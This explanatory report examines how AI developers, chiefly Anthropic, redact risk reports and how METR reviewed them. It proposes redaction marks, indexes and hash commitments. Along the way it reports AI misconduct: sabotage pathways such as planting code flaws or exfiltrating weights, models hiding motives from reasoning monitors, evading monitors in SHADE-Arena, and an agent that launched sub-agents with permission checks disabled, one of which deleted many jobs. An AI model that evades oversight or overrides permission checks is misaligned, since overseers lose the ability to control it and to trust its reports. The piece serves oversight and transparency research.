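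Reputation matters too, since developers publish new reports every few months and depend on readers believing them. If a company were caught hiding a bad result behind a security label, readers would doubt its other redactions, including the legitimate ones. But a well-placed redaction may keep readers from finding out for years.

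## What did reviewers who read the withheld text find?

A few reviewers have compared the full text of a safety report with its public version, and most of the published accounts come from METR. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three risk assessments by Anthropic. It also wrote its own report on four companies. METR mostly accepted the redactions. The larger problems it found were in what Anthropic had published, or in evidence that the company had left out of its reports altogether.

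### The pilot sabotage report

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant hidden flaws in code or copy its own weights out of the company's systems. Anthropic examined nine such pathways and concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk. It argued that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not dependably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

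On 20 August Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft, together with the proposed redactions and replacement text. It asked the team to judge the redactions on four criteria, and METR reached these conclusions:

- Scope: the redactions were relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had got.
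- Justification: Anthropic gave two reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that everything removed fell under one or the other.
- Balance: in each case, METR thought that publishing the text would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have done harm.
- Materiality: a few redactions did matter to METR's view of the report's claims. They all concerned computing power or the differences between models.

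METR also attested that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Readers can't check this themselves because they would need both versions to spot an unmarked deletion. The assurance covers only differences between the two versions, and Anthropic could have left something out of both.

The material redactions concerned how Opus 4 compared with earlier and later models. Anthropic's case depended partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the company had known for longer. To rule out a dramatic jump, Anthropic had estimated the growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR relied on this estimate to judge what Opus 4 could do. It also needed to know how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1, which Anthropic said the same report covered.

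METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information. In the final version, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR the compute estimate and some details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differ. METR agreed that this information itself should stay private.

This replacement text is better than a blank, but readers learn from it only that the evidence exists and that METR has seen it, not whether effective compute had doubled or grown tenfold. Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth and whether the model's final score on a coding test fitted earlier extrapolations, but METR wrote that it could not directly verify the accuracy of the result. On this point the public had to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic. METR's agreement that Opus 4.1 was also low-risk rested on the same kind of private information.

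### A mistaken belief about training

Besides comparing drafts, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. It did this near the start of the review. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its reasoning. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

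Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its training process had "likely disincentivized these models from revealing harmful information" in their reasoning, and that it had given METR further details.

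The correction weakened one of the report's main arguments. Anthropic had reasoned that a model with hidden motives would have to work out how to conceal them, and that monitors would see this reasoning. METR replied that if training had taught the model not to write about unwanted goals, it might conceal them by something like instinct, without reasoning about it. METR called this a significant issue but still agreed that the risk was very low, given experience with the model's predecessors and its limited abilities.

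METR found the mistake by asking about something the argument depended on, then asking again when the first answer was reassuring. A reviewer who only checked the redactions would probably have missed it, since Anthropic does not seem to have known about the mistake when writing the draft.

Anthropic later disclosed similar mistakes. In a passage of the August 2026 report that thezvi quotes, it said several training runs had accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the process that calculated their rewards. It estimated that this affected from 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic admitted that it had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more. Even a sincere answer from a developer is therefore weak evidence about its training unless someone has recently checked.

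To check the answers on its list, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee is unlikely to know about every item on a list that covers training, testing and monitoring. METR also asked whether any employee had formally reported a problem with the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic said it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage.

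METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read the review before publication. METR considered this reasonable because Anthropic had shared sensitive material. METR understood informally that Anthropic was checking for leaks and not approving its conclusions. Anthropic asked for no changes, and METR said the process had not changed its conclusions or tone.

The exchange of drafts probably had more effect than this final check. In an earlier version of its review, METR raised 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version had 12, three of them significant. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, but anyone who reads only the final review will not see how the original argument fell short. METR gave the earlier totals in a footnote but did not list the issues it had removed.

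### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

In 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the draft it received on 11 February and one of Anthropic's revision of 3 March. METR (2026) recommends the first to readers because it covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it. The second lists what changed. Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones, and readers can look up each one.

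METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the later of the two, describes five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to "public safety reasons", and METR would have added "operational security".

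These are small corrections, but only someone who had read the passages could have made them. Readers can also learn a little from them about what is missing. "Operational security" suggests that the fifth passage could help someone get past Anthropic's own defences, whereas "public safety" alone might suggest something closer to a weapon recipe.

METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little downside. Overall, the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

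Anthropic's private answers to questions seem to have mattered more. Some of them persuaded METR to drop or downgrade an objection. For example, Anthropic had scanned its simulated training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that people had then done a basic check of whether those tasks looked worse than the rest. METR therefore downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

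Anthropic also told METR about problems with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work without a monitor noticing. The company had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models. It now said the experiments had methodological flaws and the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

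METR counted private answers like these as information that Anthropic's report did not reflect, but it did not review whether each one should have been included. Someone who read only the sabotage report would have seen the five redactions and could have disputed them, but would have had no reason to ask about the experiments whose flaw METR's review made public.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one of the four claims behind this conclusion, that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It suspected that the model could often tell when a scenario was artificial, which would make good behaviour in the tests less informative. It also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

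### The right to veto a review

Under the nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could have sensitive information removed from the 2026 reviews, although METR could tell readers that this had happened. Anthropic could also veto publication because the two organisations were still piloting the process.

The March review lost some detail in this way. METR had raised a minor issue about how much Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5, and it reworded the passage to reveal less about the changes in scale and training between the two. METR still says in the published version that the changes may be too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one, but it doesn't say how large they were. METR had considered similar details material in October, but this time it said that none of its major conclusions depended on what it had removed.

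A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it. A reviewer that wants to publish, and to be invited back, has some reason to phrase criticism gently. We can't tell from the published text whether METR did so. On the other hand, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people would have suspected that the findings were bad, much as Grossman's customers suspect an unlabelled box, so a veto would have harmed Anthropic. METR says it wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not to give them a general veto.

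### A survey of 16 employees

METR was most critical of a section that had no redactions for it to assess. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the part of the February 2026 report where Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim.

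Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to show whether a model was close to replacing a researcher, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software that guides it through a task. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

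At first, only eleven had said it was unlikely, while three had said it was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic's staff then contacted the other five. According to the company, these people had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The Opus 4.6 system card did report the first answers, so an attentive reader could have found out that five people had changed their minds.

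The same reader could not have known that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR privately that this person had clearly been answering something different. METR (2026), in a summary of its original review, said Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate account would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

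The lowest answer on offer was "below 50%", which was a bigger problem than the miscount. If all 16 participants had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same result. The survey therefore could not show that the chance was very low, even if all the participants were right. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

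METR had read the survey itself, and it listed several other weaknesses:

- The title named the threshold, and the opening line told staff that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it.
- The table containing the key question was labelled as being about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months, which might have nudged people towards a low estimate.
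- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had only summaries of the conversations.
- The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, and Anthropic left out this word when it reported the result, which made the result sound slightly stronger.
- In METR's own trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, it had found reason to doubt that people judge this sort of thing accurately.

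Publishing the questions and a table of the answers would probably have done little harm. The survey contained no dangerous instructions, and competitors would have gained little from it. Anthropic didn't have to cut any text to withhold these details, because it had only given a summary of the survey. But readers were as unable to judge the section's main evidence as they would have been if the report had been "significantly redacted" in Anthropic's sense.

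METR's four criteria don't help much with this problem, because they apply only to redactions. The section relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. If a reviewer judges only the redactions, a developer that writes a thin summary can get a better review than one that writes a full account and redacts a few lines.

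METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied substantially on other evidence. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and it knew of no credible report that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research, even though the model had been in public use for months. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

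METR also questioned what Anthropic had set out to prove. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI might be dangerous without doing so. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Even a well-designed survey about replacing an entry-level researcher would not have settled this.

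Anthropic had the same right to veto this review but did not use it, and the review went out without redactions even though it found the company's evidence inadequate. Its release is better evidence that METR was free to criticise than the friendlier reviews were, although it cannot show whether METR would have written more sharply if Anthropic had no veto.

METR also reviewed only part of the February report, and noted that it had not looked at the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. The contractor platforms with no biological filters would have belonged in those sections, and the filters were still off when METR began its work on 6 March. A reviewer of those sections might have missed the gap, because Anthropic had not considered the platforms. But if the reviewer had asked whether any traffic bypassed the filters, staff might have checked, as they did the year before when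 METR asked about training. By the time the review came out, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which METR's conclusion did not apply.

The problem that led Anthropic to rely on a survey remains. Axios reported that in August the company wrote that it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer registered gains in ability. A developer with fewer useful scores to publish has to rely more on what its staff think, which makes the exact wording of the questions part of the evidence.

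### Four companies in one report

Companies usually write these reports themselves, but METR wrote the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and the companies decided which of their secrets it could contain. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March and assessed the risk that AI agents working inside a company might deliberately cause harm there.

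The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning, and see non-public evidence about how they keep agents under control. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which reposts METR's announcement, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company could then approve the non-public evidence that METR wanted to include in the public version, but had no editorial control over METR's conclusions.

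METR placed a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the public report. It said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the four companies had been important to METR's conclusions. Readers who trust METR therefore do not have to assume that every redaction hides something important. The exception also lets METR warn readers when a company has refused to release something important, without revealing what it was.

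Such a statement reduces the damage a company can do by approving only flattering evidence. The company can keep a bad result out of the public report, but METR will still have taken it into account and can say that something important is missing. However, METR can vouch only for information the companies showed it, and people may disagree with its view of what was important.

Participation was also voluntary, so a company that expected a bad assessment could decline to join. If the terms also let a company leave partway through without an announcement, the public would never know it had dropped out. The report's conclusions about the remaining companies could be sound, but they would make the industry look better than it is. METR probably has to let companies leave, because it depends on them for access. It could still publish the rules for leaving, or name every company that started.

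### The incident missing from the August report

According to The Next Web, Anthropic let the instance of Claude Mythos 5 that reviewed part of the August 2026 report read the company's internal Slack channels, documents and code. In a 24-minute review, the model checked whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew, left anything out or redacted too much.

Claude found the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful to the record. It complained about leaks into the training data and about the incident that Anthropic had redacted in full, and it also called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports".

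Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In the review, Claude also wrote that this decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Readers could not have seen that disagreement in the final rating.

Anthropic accepted the criticisms and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the ones about reassurance and training data in more detail. According to The Next Web, the reply did not address the missing incident, and the company did not explain why it had withheld all of it. Mowshowitz describes the incident as redacted "for now" and refers readers to a passage in the report's section on monitoring. Anthropic may have worried that a future model would read about the incident, as it did with its monitoring weaknesses. If so, it could publish an account once it had fixed the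 problem. But this is a guess based on where the passage appears, and readers should not have to guess why Anthropic made the report's most disputed redaction.

Another incident in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* shows what the abstracted version that Claude wanted might look like. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers holding very sensitive resources. Anthropic was neither logging nor monitoring this employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent launched other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

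This account is embarrassing and specific, and it reveals a gap in Anthropic's monitoring, which the company says still doesn't cover every employee. But it would give an attacker or a model little practical help. The fully redacted incident may be harder to describe safely, perhaps because there was little to report besides the method. Even so, Anthropic could presumably have said whether it happened in a test or in real use, whether anyone was harmed, and whether it affected the rating of "low".

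As a reviewer, Claude had one advantage over METR: it could search Anthropic's records itself. In its reviews, METR had mostly read what Anthropic chose to send and then asked questions. A reviewer without the full record would find it hard to establish that a section was more reassuring than that record.

Claude's independence was much weaker. Anthropic had made the model, had written its instructions and could have left its review out. Mythos 5 was also one of the models whose risks the report assessed. This conflict could bias the review in either direction. Training might incline a model to approve of its maker, while a model with unintended aims might argue for publishing details of a monitoring failure where later models could read them. The criticisms suggest that Claude was not simply flattering Anthropic, but they also help the company by making Claude's generally favourable verdict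 more persuasive.

One outsider, a METR staff member, spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the monitoring itself and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic said that none was as severe as those it already knew about. This could mean the worst weaknesses are hard to find, which would be reassuring. But it also means Anthropic was relying on monitors it knew had worse flaws than the ones the tester found. Mowshowitz at first took the result as good news and then changed his mind.

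He was also uneasy about the missing incident because Anthropic described the failures in its report as only a "representative sample". If the published failures are typical, one more would not greatly change a reader's view, but if Anthropic left out the worst, the sample is misleading. Claude's claim that the incident was unusually informative is slight evidence that Anthropic left out the worst, although an incident can be informative without being especially alarming.

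METR could help settle this. In August Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of the summer's hacking incidents. Anthropic could also show METR the redacted incident and ask whether it was material to the rating. METR could answer in a sentence, without giving details that a future model could learn from. Like Claude, METR would rely on Anthropic for access, and under its recent terms it could still face a veto. But METR is a separate organisation, and those terms also let it tell readers if Anthropic removed anything from its answer.

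## How should a report signal what it has withheld?

Readers can make some allowance for missing text if they know where it was and roughly what it concerned. In section 3.5 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in the public version of a risk report, and to give a brief reason where it can. The reasons it names are legal duties (including contracts), intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Version 3.4 added the duty to disclose each redaction in July 2026, though Anthropic says its previous report already met it. California law also requires large developers to describe their redactions.

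Anthropic says its reasons for redacting "include but are not limited to" those four. Section 3.5 doesn't specify whether a mark has to appear where the text was, or whether it has to show how much was removed and what kind of material it was. The company's leaders decide whether a report is "significantly redacted", but the policy doesn't require them to tell readers what they decided. It also sets no date for reviewing redactions. The section covers only risk reports, so Anthropic could cut text from a system card without a mark and still comply with it.

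### What a mark can contain

A mark can carry up to eight pieces of information. All of them help the reader, but most could also give something away.

| Part of the mark | What a reader learns | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | Which argument has lost some of its support | Which safeguard has a weakness |
| Amount removed | Whether a number, a sentence or a chapter is missing | A short name or figure, if the gap has its exact length |
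| Kind of content | Whether the gap held a method, a result or a failure | That the developer has something of that kind |
| Reason | What harm the developer fears | Usually little |
| Replacement text | Enough of the substance to follow the argument | A clue, if it is too specific |
| Materiality | Whether the conclusion depends on the missing text | Usually little |
| Who has seen it | Whether anyone independent could have objected | The name of a confidential partner |
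| When the developer will reconsider | How long the gap should last | When the developer expects to have fixed a weakness |

Developers already give some details about what they withhold, but unevenly. METR counted five passages that Anthropic had cut from its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, but each could be a single number or a whole page. Readers know even less about the appendix missing from the February 2026 report. Anthropic's contents list puts the empty heading and the next appendix on the same page, so the page numbers don't show how long the original was. A rounded figure such as "about two pages" would be enough.

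A stated reason for withholding something is more useful when it is specific. "Public safety" could be the reason for leaving out a weapon recipe or a gap in the company's monitoring. When Anthropic withheld monitoring weaknesses in August, it gave a more specific reason, which was to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A reader who knows both the reason and the kind of content withheld can also notice when they don't match, for example if a developer cites privacy for leaving out an average score.

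Anthropic also supplied replacement text for the monitoring weaknesses. According to rud.is (2026), it admitted in the public version that its monitoring did not cover all of its AI agents' work and could be switched off in simple ways. It supplied no comparable text for the incident that, according to The Next Web, it cut in full.

Of the eight, a statement of materiality is probably the one readers most need and least often get. Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that he would take the August report as modestly good news if its published failures were representative and "the redacted ones don't change things much". He had no way to find out. A yes or no from Anthropic would have been only the company's word, but he could have held the company to it later.

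A report should also say who has read the full text. In a notice in its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) listed its technical employees, an internal group called the Stress-Testing Team, and METR, an outside organization. It said it had asked the Stress-Testing Team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview has a similar notice. An outside reader's judgment is more useful to the public than an inside reader's, because an outsider has less of a stake in the answer. METR (2025) found that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified, on balance, the redactions in the pilot report.

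Until July 2026, Anthropic was due to give the full risk report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises the full report to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a "minimally-redacted" version. A risk report can therefore exist in three versions, and a mark in the public one could show whether most of the staff can read the missing text or only a few hundred people can.

Each new risk report could list the redactions in the previous one, publish the text that no longer needs protection, and explain why the rest still does.

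### One sentence in three versions

The following example is invented. A developer tests a model on laboratory troubleshooting. In the full report, one sentence gives the overall score and then names the step in making a weapon on which the model did best. The developer has a good reason not to name the step in public. If it silently shortens the sentence, readers see this:

> The model scored 48% on our laboratory troubleshooting test, below the expert average of 60%.

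If it blacks out the rest of the sentence, they see this:

> The model scored 48% on our laboratory troubleshooting test, below the expert average of 60%, ████████████████████.

With a full mark, they see this:

> The model scored 48% on our laboratory troubleshooting test, below the expert average of 60%. [Redaction 12. About 20 words, naming a laboratory step. Reason: public safety. In general terms: on questions about one difficult step, the model outscored every expert. This affects our conclusion in section 4. One external reviewer has read the full text. We will reconsider this redaction in our next risk report.]

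The first version gives readers no reason to doubt that the model is weaker than the experts. The second shows that the sentence went on, but the missing words could just as well be "although it refused to answer a third of the questions". Only the third shows that the model is strong at the step that matters most despite its low average, which lets readers ask whether the developer's safeguards cover that step.

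An attacker can learn from the third version that the model is good at some difficult step. They would still have to find out which step and get past the safeguards, so the benefit to the reader seems worth the risk in this case. The third version is also several times as long as the first, so in a report with dozens of cuts, the developer could print only each redaction's number in the text and put the rest in a list at the back.

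### The list that agencies give to judges

US courts have used lists of this kind for half a century. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency can withhold records that fall under any of nine exemptions, including those for classified information and trade secrets. In the early 1970s a law professor, Robert Vaughn, asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how other agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, saying only in general terms that the documents were exempt. Vaughn could hardly dispute this without seeing the documents, and the judges did not want to search through all of them without help.

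In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington required the government to justify its claims for withholding text in detail and to index them, so that each justification matched a particular part of a document. An entry in a Vaughn index typically gives the document's date, author and subject, names the exemption, and explains why it applies. The agency also has to show that it could not separate out and release more of the text. A judge who still has doubts can read the document in private.

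An agency normally writes this index only after a requester sues. But the Act also requires the agency to show, on the pages it releases, how much it deleted and under which exemption. These marks must appear at the place of the deletion if that is technically feasible.

### The statement that companies give to investors

Companies that redact their contracts have to say much less about what they cut. Under Regulation S-K, the US rules on what listed companies must disclose, a company can cut terms from most contracts it files if those terms are not material and are of a kind it treats as private or confidential. It has to mark the contract as redacted in its list of exhibits, state prominently on the contract's first page that it has left out information meeting both conditions, and put brackets wherever it has made a cut. It doesn't have to show how much is missing or explain why a particular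 term is sensitive.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask a company for the full text of a redacted contract and the company's analysis of the cuts. If the analysis doesn't support the cuts, SEC staff can ask the company to refile the contract with less text removed.

These rules were stricter before 2019, when a company had to apply for permission to redact and the permission eventually expired. Companies can still apply, but few have reason to. The 2019 rule let a company cut a term without permission, but only if publishing it would probably harm the company competitively. The SEC has since dropped that condition. The research on redacted contracts suggests that some companies use this freedom to hide bad news.

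| | Freedom of information cases | Redacted contracts | Section 3.5 of Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of each cut | On the page, if feasible | Brackets | Not specified |
| Amount removed | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Reason | A named exemption, with a detailed explanation in court | One standard statement for all cuts | Brief, and often very general |
| Materiality | Not a test for withholding | The company must state that the text is not material | Not required |
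| Outsider who can read the full text | The judge | SEC staff | An external reviewer, in some cases |
| Expiry date | None | Only under the older procedure | None |

The Vaughn index is the better model for AI developers because it lists each cut with a reason specific enough to dispute. Its main drawback is the work involved. Courts let agencies with many thousands of pages describe them by category or submit a sample, but a developer that has cut a few dozen passages from one report has less need of such shortcuts. An index also relies on someone who can compare it with the full text. No judge would do this for a developer's index, so an external reviewer would have to.

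Developers could borrow two things from the securities rules: the statement on the first page, which even a hurried reader will see, and the old expiry date. The materiality rule would need to change, because a company may not redact a material term at all, whereas an AI developer sometimes has to withhold a material fact that would help someone build a weapon. The developer should therefore say whether each cut is material, and send the material ones to an outside reviewer. The developer's own answer would also be less trustworthy than a listed company's, because a company that misleads investors about what is material risks an action for fraud.

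### How a hash commitment works

Unlike these marks, a hash commitment can stop a developer from quietly rewriting the hidden text after an incident and then claiming to have warned about it. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of letters and digits. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-3, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string.

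A developer could use one for a redacted passage as follows:

1. It saves the full passage in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through the hash function and prints the resulting string beside the redaction.
3. It keeps the file, including the random number, secret and unchanged.
4. When the danger has passed, it publishes the file. Anyone can run the same function on it and check that the string matches the one in the original report.

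The random number stops outsiders from confirming a guess at the missing text. Suppose that text is "The model scored 71 out of 100". An outsider who guessed the wording could compute the string for every score from 0 to 100 and find the match in a fraction of a second. If the developer adds a random number of 256 binary digits, the outsider has to guess that too, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. Names, dates, scores and yes-or-no answers need this protection, but a long technical report needs it less because nobody is likely to guess every word.

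If the text matches the hash, readers know that the developer has not changed it since publishing the hash. They still can't tell whether the text is true or complete, because the developer could have hashed a false account or never written down some incidents.

A developer could also cheat by committing to several versions. It could publish strings for two contradictory risk assessments and later reveal only the assessment that turned out to be right. To prevent this, readers need to know how many commitments the developer has made and what happened to each.

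### Anthropic's commitments on software flaws

Anthropic used this method in April 2026, when it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99% had no patch yet, so the company could not describe them safely. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published SHA-3 hashes of documents that they said described particular flaws or contained working attacks, and promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. They did not publish the dates of those reports, so readers could not tell when each document was due.

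In the appendix to the post, Anthropic lists 15 hashes, sorted by what the flaw affects, such as web browsers, cryptography libraries or a phone's lock screen. For one flaw, in software that runs virtual machines, the post comes close to fully marking what it withheld. Carlini and colleagues did not name the product, and explained that its makers had not yet fixed the flaw. They described in general terms what an attacker could do with it, and added that the model had failed to turn it into a working attack, which helps readers judge the model's abilities.

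Carlini and colleagues warn in a footnote to their post that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

Anthropic later built a public ledger for the flaws its models find. *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of each hashed document, including the project's name, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. The company fixes the order and spacing of the text, because a stray space would change the hash. The page does not list a random number among the contents. That is probably not a serious weakness for documents this detailed, but copying the format for a one-line test result would be a mistake.

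The ledger also limits how selectively Anthropic can report its findings. The company never removes a hash, and it labels the entry for any finding it withdraws. But if it withdraws a finding before publishing the details, readers see only the hash, the label and a date. They have to trust that Anthropic withdrew the finding because it was, say, a duplicate, and not because it was embarrassing.

Anthropic (2026) says the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Anyone who wants to prove when a text existed should therefore rely on the day the hash appeared in public, ideally in a copy archived by someone else.

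A commitment is of little use until the developer opens it. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reviewed the ledger about three weeks after its launch. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without any published details, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. He also found Anthropic's deadlines unclear. One part of its disclosure policy aims for publication after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is sooner, but another allows a further 45 days after a patch. The policy has exceptions as well.

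The ledger has improved in some ways. Garrity had noticed that it lacked a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had already described in public. By 2 November, Anthropic had added the flaw, and the ledger had grown to 7,349 entries. When three of the ledger's totals fell between October and November, Anthropic explained that it had found duplicates and stopped counting them.

The simplest way to use a hash in a safety report would be to publish one for the whole unredacted document on the day the public version appears. Drafts change during a review, and the hash would let METR, a regulator and a member of staff each confirm that they had read the same final text, even if the public never sees it. Separate hashes for each redacted passage would let the developer reveal one passage for checking while keeping the rest secret. Only the whole-document hash is useful for a weapon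 recipe, which a developer should never publish.

### When the mark reveals the secret

Developers can object that carefully marking a redaction sometimes reveals what was removed. In 2004 the cryptographers David Naccache and Claire Whelan studied an intelligence memo that the White House had released with words blacked out. They used the width of one gap, the typeface and a dictionary to work out that the missing word was probably "Egyptian". A developer can avoid this particular leak by making every gap the same size and rounding the word count.

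Other leaks are harder to avoid, so the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency leave out the amount deleted and the exemption claimed if showing them would harm the interest that the exemption protects. Sometimes even the existence of a record is secret. In the 1970s the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its efforts to stop the press from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the appeals court accepted that an agency might need to answer this way, but said it should first explain its position in public as fully as it could. A judge could then examine any secret part of the explanation in private.

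Marking where a report has been cut can reveal a weakness. Anthropic told readers of its August report that it had withheld caveats on six of its ten controls for model weights, but not which six. Marking the six would have shown a thief where to start. A general notice was safer in this case, and readers lost fairly little because Anthropic gave the number and confined the notice to one short list. They know that most of the controls have some limitation, but they can't tell whether the ones they care about do.

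A single notice covering a whole report is much less useful to readers than a mark at each cut. If Anthropic had put one sentence about redactions at the front of its 186-page August report and left the text unmarked, readers could not have told which conclusions depended on withheld material, and would have had to doubt all of them or none. A general notice also makes it easier to hide a weak reason behind a strong one. In the pilot report, Anthropic marked each cut but gave its two reasons, misuse and commercial sensitivity, only once. Readers who accepted only the first reason could not tell which cuts to dispute.

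A note that text has been removed may help an attacker if it appears beside the safeguard it concerns. The developer can sometimes avoid this by putting the note at the start of the chapter and stating how many cuts it made, why it made them and whether they are material. The developer can also give an external reviewer the exact locations, and the reviewer can say whether marking them publicly would have helped an attacker.

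If even the existence of something is secret, such as a break-in that the police are still investigating, the developer needs a standard sentence saying that the report may omit such matters. The sentence must appear in every report, including those that omit nothing of that kind, or its presence would reveal that there is a secret. Because it tells readers almost nothing, the developer should rely on it only for the few omissions where even a count of withheld items would do harm, and should let a reviewer check this.

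## What must a report still show for outsiders to find the judgement calls?

To judge a safety claim, readers need to see how the developer reasoned from a danger to a decision, and where it had to make a judgement call because the evidence was inconclusive. If a developer cuts this information, readers can't follow its argument, even if it marks every cut honestly. A developer can publish most of this information while keeping every test question secret.

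### A score just below the threshold

In a hypothetical case, a developer writes 250 questions about dangerous laboratory work and publishes none of them. Biologists with relevant PhDs answer 40% correctly, and the developer uses that score as its threshold for stronger safeguards. A new model answers 93 questions correctly, or about 37%. The developer announces that the model has not met the threshold.

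The 250 questions are a sample of all those the developer could have asked, so the score depends partly on luck. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, an approximate 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here the interval runs from about 31% to 43%, which includes the 40% threshold. If the developer repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the model's true rate. A model with a true rate of exactly 40% would get 93 or fewer questions right about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence that this model falls short of the experts.

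A reader who hasn't seen a single question can work all this out. They can also see that someone had to decide how to read such a close score. The developer could have used any of these rules:

| Rule for meeting the threshold | Fewest correct answers needed | Verdict on 93 |
|---|---|---|
| The score is at least 40% | 100 | Not met |
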